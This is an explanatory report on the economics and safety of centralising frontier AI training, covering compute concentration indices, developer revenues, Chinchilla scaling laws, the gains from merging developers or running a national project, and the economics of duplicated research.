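# Centralisation of frontier AI: the economic and safety arguments for and against training in a few systems

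## What does it mean to centralise frontier AI, and how concentrated is it now?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In late 2026 they include the systems behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A handful of companies train such models, and few other organisations could afford to. Centralisation means moving this training into even fewer organisations, through market forces, mergers or a government decision. The extreme case is a single project, in which one organisation trains every frontier model in a country, an alliance or the world.

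People disagree about whether this would be good. Supporters expect a pooled effort to produce more capable models, avoid duplicated work, reduce the pressure to cut safety testing in order to be first, and make theft harder. Opponents fear that whoever ran the project could seize political power or write the rules in their own favour, that income would flow to fewer owners, and that a flaw in a model everyone relied on would affect everyone at once. Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that economies of scale may push the market towards concentration anyway. The research organisation Forethought compared one Western project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and guessed that centralising was "probably net bad", but called the question very unclear.

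### Making and running a frontier model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. The result depends on the model's weights, many billions of numbers that start out random. During training, the developer's software gives the model a passage with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage called post-training, the developer trains the same weights on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers, so that the model follows instructions instead of just continuing text.

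Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the usual measure of a training run's size. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its records to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

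Training produces a file of weights. Running the model on a new request is called inference. Each request takes new computation, so the cost of serving users grows with use, whereas the developer pays for the main training run only once per model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Most leading American developers therefore keep their weights secret and sell access through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

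Both training and inference run on AI chips, processors that carry out many multiplications in parallel. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. More computing power lets a company produce better models, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains, and developers want more of it than they can get. OpenAI, which discloses its capacity in units of electrical power, had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went on experiments rather than finished models.

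### Training, ownership and access

Concentrated training means that few organisations produce frontier models. Concentrated ownership means that few people decide what happens to the weights, including whether to sell, alter or publish them. Concentrated access means that few people can use the models, or that all users depend on terms set by one seller. Each can change without the others changing.

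Training and access can be concentrated to different degrees. If one developer trained every frontier model and published the weights, training would be fully concentrated, but anyone with the chips could run the models. Forethought describes another mixture, in which a single project trains the models and many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. Conversely, ten developers could each train a frontier model and reserve it for their own staff.

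Owning shares in a company does not always bring control of it. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, according to an account of the prospectus in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Anthropic also owns hardly any of the chips that run Claude. It has contracts for computing power with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX), among others, according to the same account. Google and SpaceXAI train competing models, so Anthropic depends on rivals for some of its computing power.

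### Four degrees of centralisation

At the dispersed end of the scale, a few competing firms each hold their own model weights and decide what to train and when to release it. This is broadly the situation in late 2026.

Firms may instead stay separate but coordinate. They might agree on common safety tests or a slower pace of development, or share research results and computing power. This leaves the number of developers unchanged, but they make fewer decisions independently.

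A national project would put all of one country's frontier training under one organisation, which the state might own, direct or merely license. It would still have rivals abroad. The Western project that Forethought considers would be about as centralised. It would merge the efforts of the United States and its allies to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), while China continued to compete with it.

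An international project would centralise frontier AI the most, with one organisation answering to several governments and training all the world's frontier models. If a major power stayed out, the project would be more like a large national one, because it would still have a competitor. Plans for single projects differ considerably in how they divide control.

### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the number of developers at the frontier, which depends on the cut-off used. In its 2025 study of thresholds, Epoch AI counted a model as near the frontier if its training used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. By that rule, the historical median is three models a year, and there would be 11 in 2030 if the trend continues. On the same trend, about 30 models would have passed a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start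 of 2030. These are counts of models, and one developer may train several.

A count also treats a giant and a straggler alike. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use when they review mergers, corrects for this by squaring each firm's market share, in percentage points, and adding up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the squares of those shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is their sum, is 3,000. A monopoly would score 10,000, and four equal firms would score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 in this example. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise to 3,400. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

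The index does not change when firms agree to coordinate, because they keep separate shares. It also does not account for one developer renting its chips from another. The result depends on what the shares measure and which firms are included in the market.

### The position in late 2026

No company leads on every measure. Google owns the most AI chips. OpenAI probably used the most computing power at the end of 2025, and it has the most popular chatbot. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT at more than 1.2 billion weekly users, with Google's Gemini and Meta AI at about one billion each. Anthropic has higher revenue than OpenAI, based on the available figures.

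Five American developers control the most computing power. Epoch AI estimated how much each was using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. It measured this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the peak calculating speed of a developer's mix of chips. The last two columns show a concentration index calculated from Epoch's central estimates.

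| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

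The index is about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 firms of equal size. The intervals are wide enough that the top two could easily be in the reverse order, and the list covers only American companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the research has not yet gone further, and that the leading Chinese developers belong at the frontier in principle. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, a survey on an investors' website, names Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the makers of high-ranking Chinese models. These companies use far fewer chips and mostly publish their weights, so the number of developers to count depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the leaders. The frontier has five members when measured by computing power, but may have eight or nine when measured by model quality.

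Chip ownership follows a different pattern, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. ("Hyperscalers" are the companies with the largest data centres.) Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about a quarter of the world total, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, to Google alone, and just over 5% to all Chinese companies combined. On those rounded figures, Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI alone was using. The Chinese estimate excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

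In the same figures, the world total is around 20 million, of which the five developers in the table used roughly 30%. This fits the argument of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Much of the rest serves cloud customers, or powers advertising and search. Owners could in principle switch some of it to training, so developers' shares could change even if the total number of chips did not.

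AI computing power is also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips (*AI chips* page, November 2026). Governments hold little of this capacity directly, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities held a shrinking share of the largest AI computing clusters. A state that wanted its own frontier project would therefore have to buy, borrow or requisition most of the hardware.

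Capital spending suggests that the big owners will stay big. Understanding AI reports that the same five companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months, their spending equalled 2.3% of American GDP. These totals cover all capital expenditure, not only AI. All but Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in and have to raise outside money. The only figure for China is weaker evidence, a Goldman Sachs projection cited by Heffernan of about $102 billion in 2026 for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, against $764 billion for the American five.

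Revenue is the hardest of these quantities to compare. Anthropic has published accounts, most recently in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 2 November. The filing puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI has published nothing comparable. Its third-quarter figure of $10 billion comes from an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the company declined to comment. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) gives revenue for the earlier quarters, which the news site The Information had reported.

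| Revenue in 2026, $ billion | Anthropic (from its filings) | OpenAI (press reports, unconfirmed) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Nine months | 33.2 | 22.4 |

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, as the Russian technology site iXBT points out in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

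Press reports often give a run rate instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, but these figures have proved unreliable. On 29 September, Mills (2026) put OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion in *Scoop*, an Axios article. Nine days later, Mills (2026) lowered the figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Understanding AI cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $81 billion for Anthropic's run rate in October.

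Even this much information is unavailable for the other three developers, which do their AI work inside larger companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google and Meta do not disclose hard numbers for what AI adds to their advertising and other products. Building a concentration index based on revenue would therefore require guessing three of the five developers' shares.

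## Does pooling computing power produce a more capable model?

Pooling computing power would probably produce a more capable model, but the advantage would be modest and one-time. If four equal developers merged and trained one model with all their chips, they would reach a given size of training run about ten months earlier than any of them could alone. Scaling laws are the reason to expect a better model from a bigger run. These formulas, estimated from experiments, relate a model's size and the amount of its training text to how well it predicts what comes next.

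### Scaling laws

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the best-known scaling law. They trained more than 400 language models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The smallest models had about 70 million parameters (individual weights) and the largest more than 16 billion. This formula summarises the results:

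L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Together these two terms are the reducible loss, which a developer can lower by spending more. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, E, α and β from their experiments.

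Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that model and text should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, which was more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. It also did better on a large range of other tests.

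If a developer divides its compute C in the best way, both shrinking terms fall at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

Each fourfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss. Since less remains each time, developers pay four times as much for a smaller absolute improvement.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the formula by re-estimating its constants from about 240 results, which they read off a published chart using the position and colour of each dot. The original constants fitted these results badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla. The original team confirmed that this happened because their fitting software had stopped before it found the best values. The corrected constants gave a ratio of about 20 and a slightly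 higher return to compute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports another set of constants, from 217 of the smaller runs, with an even higher return to compute.

These corrections did not change the main finding, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the fitting method as widely used. Developers sometimes deliberately depart from the ratio of 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. A merged developer with many customers would have the same reason to use some of its extra compute to train models that are cheaper to run instead of the most capable one.

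### Merging four developers

Suppose four developers have equal computing power, and each puts the same share of it into its largest training run. If they merge and keep that share the same, the largest run becomes four times as big. The table shows the results of applying the formula for reducible loss to this case with each of the three sets of exponents.

| Estimate | α | β | Fall in reducible loss with 4 times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
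|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 19% | 88 times |
| Replication (2024) | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 22% | 49 times |
| Later refit (2026) | 0.3511 | 0.4587 | 24% | 33 times |

The merger would cut the reducible loss by roughly a fifth but hardly change the total loss. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. With the 2024 constants, a run of that size would have a loss of 1.864 at best, and one four times bigger would reach 1.854. The model's typical probability for the correct next token would rise from 15.5% to 15.7%, and even a perfect model would reach only 16.2%. These figures are a rough guide, because the fixed-budget experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

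Small changes in loss can still matter. With the same constants, the formula puts Chinchilla's reducible loss 14% below Gopher's, and Chinchilla's test scores were clearly better. The merger would cut reducible loss by a larger percentage but a smaller absolute amount (0.010 against 0.026). The formula does not show whether the percentage or the absolute cut better predicts what a model can do.

The gain is easier to express as time. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the central rate, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 / ln 5 = 0.86 years, or about ten months. The interval gives a range of nine to twelve months. After the merger, the combined developer has no equal-sized developers left to merge with, and its compute grows only as fast as it can obtain new chips, so its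 lead over the old schedule stays at ten months.

Ten months of growth in compute is also worth less than ten months of overall AI progress, because developers improve their methods over the same period. If better methods accounted for half of all progress, the merged developer's model would be about as good as the one the separate firms would have built five months later.

At the end of 2025, the five American developers with the most computing power used about 3.5 times as much in total as OpenAI did alone, so pooling all of it would put the largest training run about nine months ahead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. OpenAI therefore gained slightly more from one year of ordinary growth than it would have gained by absorbing the other four. Anthropic's spending on compute is also rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading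 AI companies*.

Developers can also pool chips without merging. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The deal gives Anthropic more computing power, as a merger would, but both companies continue to develop their own models.

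### GPT-5 and reinforcement learning

Hoffmann's formula applies to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since about September 2024, much of the improvement in developers' models has come from reinforcement learning during post-training. The model attempts a task many times, and the training software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. A developer can therefore produce a better model without a larger pre-training run.

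OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the model probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many useful tasks. Until then, developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would give the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies with the test. Even so, it is larger than the fourfold gain from the merger.

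A developer with better methods can also beat a rival's larger training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is an outsider's account of OpenAI's thinking, so it is weak evidence about the models.

There is evidence, however, that more pre-training still produced a better model in GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow predicted its test scores from the trend across eight Llama 3 models. Meta released these within eight months, so their methods were probably similar and the main difference was compute. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the prediction, but OpenAI had meanwhile found a cheaper way to improve its models.

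Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training initially used so little of the total compute that developers could multiply it without adding much overall. Once it is a large part, multiplying it further requires much more compute overall, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more than GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning does not yet have a scaling law as well tested as the one for pre-training. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling it up mainly makes models more expensive to run. A reply listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* objects that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, and that the data on scaling are limited.

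### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

A government could add money as well as pool existing chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how large a training run the United States could manage if it did both. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. NASA received 0.8% at the height of the Apollo Moon programme. Berg and Ho used the higher figure, equal to about $244 billion a year, and assumed the AI project would spend this much for three years.

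Berg and Ho assumed that 80% of the money would go on hardware, that a dollar would buy 30% more computing power each year, and that the project would run all its chips for 100 days on a single model. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed and use a faster, less precise number format, the run would total about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which they put around two years ahead of schedule. By extrapolating Nvidia's sales instead, they estimated that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 lies between the two estimates and is about 500 times the largest run at the time of writing.

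Berg and Ho attribute about one year of the lead to pooling alone, because it would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. The total lead also depends on how fast private training runs would otherwise grow. The largest run they knew of was Grok-3, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. If the largest private run grew fivefold each year from there, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2028, only one year after their date for the national project. With fourfold growth, it would get there in about August 2029, and the lead would be 20 months.

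Private spending has since passed the sum that Berg and Ho assumed. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP. That is four times the Apollo figure. The five largest American owners of data centres spent nearly the Apollo figure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, on AI and other projects combined.

The stock of chips has also grown quickly. The United States held the equivalent of about 14 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, assuming it had 72% of a world total of 20 million. The world total tripled that year, and at that pace the American stock would have passed 27 million during 2026. A national project on the scale of Apollo would therefore add little to what companies already spend. Most of its effect would come from reassigning existing chips to one user.

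A government could take more computing power than the AI developers' own share. All the AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 had about eight times the computing power that OpenAI was using. Putting them all into one project would provide an increase equal to about 16 months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. It would also interrupt the chatbots, cloud services and advertising systems that run on them.

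### Chips, power and distance

Merging developers does not increase the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers could not make AI chips any faster in 2025 because they were short of memory and advanced packaging capacity (packaging is the step that joins processors and memory into one unit). A merged developer would face the same shortages, although the companies that formed it would no longer bid against each other.

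Electricity limits how much of the hardware can work on one model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that American data centres might have about 30 gigawatts available for AI by 2030. It guessed that the largest company would control a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one training run, which would give the run 8 gigawatts. A single project that controlled all 30 gigawatts could put 24 into one run if it used the same 80%. This threefold increase would be worth about eight months of progress.

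Berg and Ho calculated that their national project would need 7.4 gigawatts, while New York City uses an average of 5.7. They thought the country could supply that much power, because developers already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and the government has legal powers to put its own orders first. They were less sure about chips, because a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply just when a government most wanted such a project.

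Different developers' chips are often thousands of kilometres apart. To train one model across many sites, a developer can put a copy of the weights at each site and give each copy different text. The sites then exchange their adjustments to the weights so that the copies stay identical. This requires very fast connections because the adjustments for a large model are large. Epoch AI calculated that links of 4 to 20 petabits a second, in line with the trend for existing data centres, would support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It concluded that power would be harder to secure than bandwidth.

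Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that developers have already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters of chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. A merged developer would also inherit different kinds of chip, and its engineers would have to make them work together or give each kind a separate job. Anthropic uses processors from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's.

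Volunteers who pool their computers over the internet are limited by much slower connections. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, tens of millions of times less than the links between large data centres carry. Epoch AI finds that this kind of training is growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but thinks volunteer groups are unlikely to gather enough compute for a frontier model this decade.

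Pooling could become more valuable if training compute starts to grow more slowly. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs cannot keep getting longer. Many already last more than 100 days. If their length keeps increasing about 1.4-fold a year, runs will last a year by around 2029, and the methods chosen at the start of a run would be out of date by its end. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a merger that quadrupled a developer's compute would equal 13 months of growth instead of ten.

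### Experiments and management

The merger example assumes that the developers want a run four times larger, which they could already have if they spent less on experiments. In 2024, the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. The figures for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released.

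OpenAI could have quadrupled its spending on final training runs without a merger by raising their share of its compute spending from about 10% to 40%. It presumably expected to learn more from experiments. A merged developer might likewise put most of its added compute into research. This could improve its methods faster, and ending duplicated experiments would free up more compute.

Some experiments have to happen in order, however. Before a very large run, developers train a series of smaller models to find out which methods still work at larger scales, and they need the results of one test to design the next. More chips do not remove this wait. Berg and Ho cite these steps as a reason a thousandfold increase by 2027 might be too fast. They suggest that such delays may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed much more human effort than OpenAI had expected.

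A merged developer would also need to be well managed. If it got only a quarter as much out of each chip as the best of the four original firms, its advantage would disappear. Separate firms try different research plans, and the one with the best plan can pull ahead. A single project might choose a worse plan and have no competitor to reveal the mistake. It could have several teams compete, but it would then have to divide its compute among them again. In its comparison of one Western project with several, Forethought lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the reasons centralising might slow the United States down, and leaves open whether they would outweigh the extra compute.

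Nobody has merged several frontier developers, so there is no direct evidence of how much efficiency a merger would lose. However, existing companies differ in what they achieve with their compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute, more than most leading models of the time, but Epoch AI found that it did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

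## How much work do rival developers duplicate, and is it wasted?

Rival developers almost certainly repeat some of each other's experiments, but outsiders can't measure how many because the developers keep most of their results secret. A merger could stop this repetition, but it could also stop duplication that is worth paying for.

Suppose a developer spends $10 million to learn that a change to its training method does not help. If a rival later spends the same amount to learn the same thing, the second experiment is a waste, unless the first result was doubtful and needed checking. If the rival instead tries a different method for the same goal, the second attempt raises the chance that somebody succeeds, because neither company knows beforehand which method will work. Developers and their customers also pay for back-ups that they hope not to need, such as a second model or a second supplier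 of chips.

### Final runs, experiments and customers

The most detailed figures on how a leading developer divides its computing are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI combined press reports of investor documents with its own estimates of training costs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million, or 7% of the two combined.

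These numbers are rough. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections, and they presumably exclude what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the models, trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low figures multiply to $130 million and the high ones to $1.2 billion.

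OpenAI's budget has since grown several times over. It was projected to spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on all computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 total, according to Epoch AI.

If n equal developers all do the same piece of work, merging them saves (n − 1)/n of the combined resources they use for it. Suppose four such developers each use 10% of their research and development computing for final training runs, as OpenAI did. Replacing four sets of final runs with one would save 7.5% of their combined computing. Merging the other 90% could save more, depending on how much of it is duplicated. If the other three developers exactly duplicated half of each developer's remaining work, merging would save another 34%. If they duplicated only a tenth, it would save another 7%.

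The total saving would therefore be about 41% in the first case and 14% in the second. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, the larger saving would equal nearly six months of growth, and the smaller one less than two.

### Secrecy and publication

To find out which case is closer to the truth, somebody would have to compare the developers' records of their experiments, including the failures, but outsiders mostly see the models that companies release. Historians of science have a similar problem. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) points out that historians have found many cases of people independently making the same discovery, but seldom have records of those who tried and failed, so these cases understate how much effort overlapped.

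Some overlap would occur by chance even if no developer copied another. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) simulated research as darts thrown at random at a board with 100 possible results. When 100 darts were thrown, about 36 landed on a result that had already been hit. With 20 darts, the expected number of repeats would be fewer than two. Rivals who work in secret will therefore repeat each other more when they run many experiments on few promising ideas. A single project with a shared record of its experiments could avoid most of these repeats.

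Publication gives separate developers some of the same benefit. For example, any developer can use the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues without repeating the training runs behind it. Open weights save more work, because a developer that downloads another company's model can skip pre-training and start with post-training.

Developers also learn from rivals that publish nothing. Epoch AI lists rumours, close study of a model's behaviour and distillation (training one model on another's answers) as ways this happens. Knowing that something is possible can also help. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which concluded that by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organisations could have built one as soon as they knew it could be done.

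If followers can skip experiments this way, they should spend a larger share of their research budget on final runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on research and development computing over the periods it studied. MiniMax's share for final runs was more than double OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share was not much higher than OpenAI's, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, close to Z.ai's, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the cost of the experiments behind those models. Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive.

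A company that publishes a useful method gives up some of its lead, so commercial developers are likely to withhold the results that would save their rivals the most work. Academic scientists have more reason to publish, since the credit for a discovery goes to whoever announces it first.

### Races with too many entrants

Economists have studied wasteful duplication mainly through patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to finish takes the whole reward. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models n identical firms that each pay a sum x at the start. This gives each firm a constant rate h(x) of finishing per year. The rates add up, so the expected wait for the invention is 1/(n × h(x)) years. A discount rate r makes the reward worth less the longer it takes to arrive.

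In a simple version of this race, the invention is worth $10 billion on the day a firm completes it. Each firm pays $1 billion and has a success rate of 0.1 a year, so one firm working alone would take ten years on average. With n firms and a discount rate of 10% a year, the invention's expected value today, in billions of dollars, is 10 × 0.1n/(0.1n + 0.1), or 10n/(n + 1).

| Firms | Expected wait (years) | Value today ($ billion) | Total cost ($ billion) | Net gain ($ billion) |
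|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 9 | 0.0 |

Two firms would be best for society. A third makes the invention arrive sooner, but this is worth $0.8 billion and costs $1 billion. The third firm joins anyway, because it has a one-in-three chance of winning and so expects $2.5 billion. Firms keep entering until there are nine. Each then expects to win only what it spends, so together they spend as much as the invention is worth.

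Loury also let the firms choose how much to spend. For a given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society, because its spending raises its own chance of winning partly by lowering its rivals' chances. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation past the socially best level. The resulting research may be too fast and too cautious.

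Frontier AI fits these models only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at least $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so one developer's success does not make a rival's work worthless. Loury also set aside the possibility that an invention benefits the public more than the firm that makes it. When it does, firms have too little reason to invest. *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, presents a model in which the total amount of research does not depend on the number of firms and is less than society would want.

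Growth economists often represent duplication with a single exponent. In the version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the flow of new ideas is proportional to Rᵝ, where R is total research effort and β is at most 1 (Jones wrote it as λ). If β is 1, twice the effort produces twice the ideas. If β is 0.5, four times the effort produces only twice the ideas, because researchers duplicate more of each other's work. Jones and John Williams put realistic numbers into such a model in 2000 and found that markets usually do too little research even after allowing for duplication. The exponent applies to total effort, whoever employs the researchers, so a merger of four developers would produce more ideas from the same effort only if their staff duplicated less work afterwards.

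### Several attempts at the same goal

Trying several methods at once can be worth the cost when nobody knows which will work. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, three attempts give a 49% chance of at least one success and six give 74%. These figures hold only if one team's failure doesn't make another's more likely. That isn't true when all the teams use the same method, because the method itself may be unworkable. If the method has a 40% chance of being workable, and each team has a 50% chance of succeeding with it if it is, one team's chance is still 20%, but additional teams help much less.

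| Attempts | Independent methods | Same method, separate teams | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% | 20% |
| 6 | 74% | 39% | 20% |

If all the teams use the same method, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 40%, however many teams there are. Going from three teams to six raises that chance by 25 percentage points if their methods are independent, but by only 4 points if they share one.

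Under the formula, variety raises the chance of success, and either six companies or six teams in one company could provide it. If a merged developer instead put everything into one attempt, that attempt would need a 74% chance of success to match six independent ones. Dasgupta and Maskin likewise argue that "parallelism need not imply waste", except where the returns to scale from a single large project outweigh the benefits of trying several.

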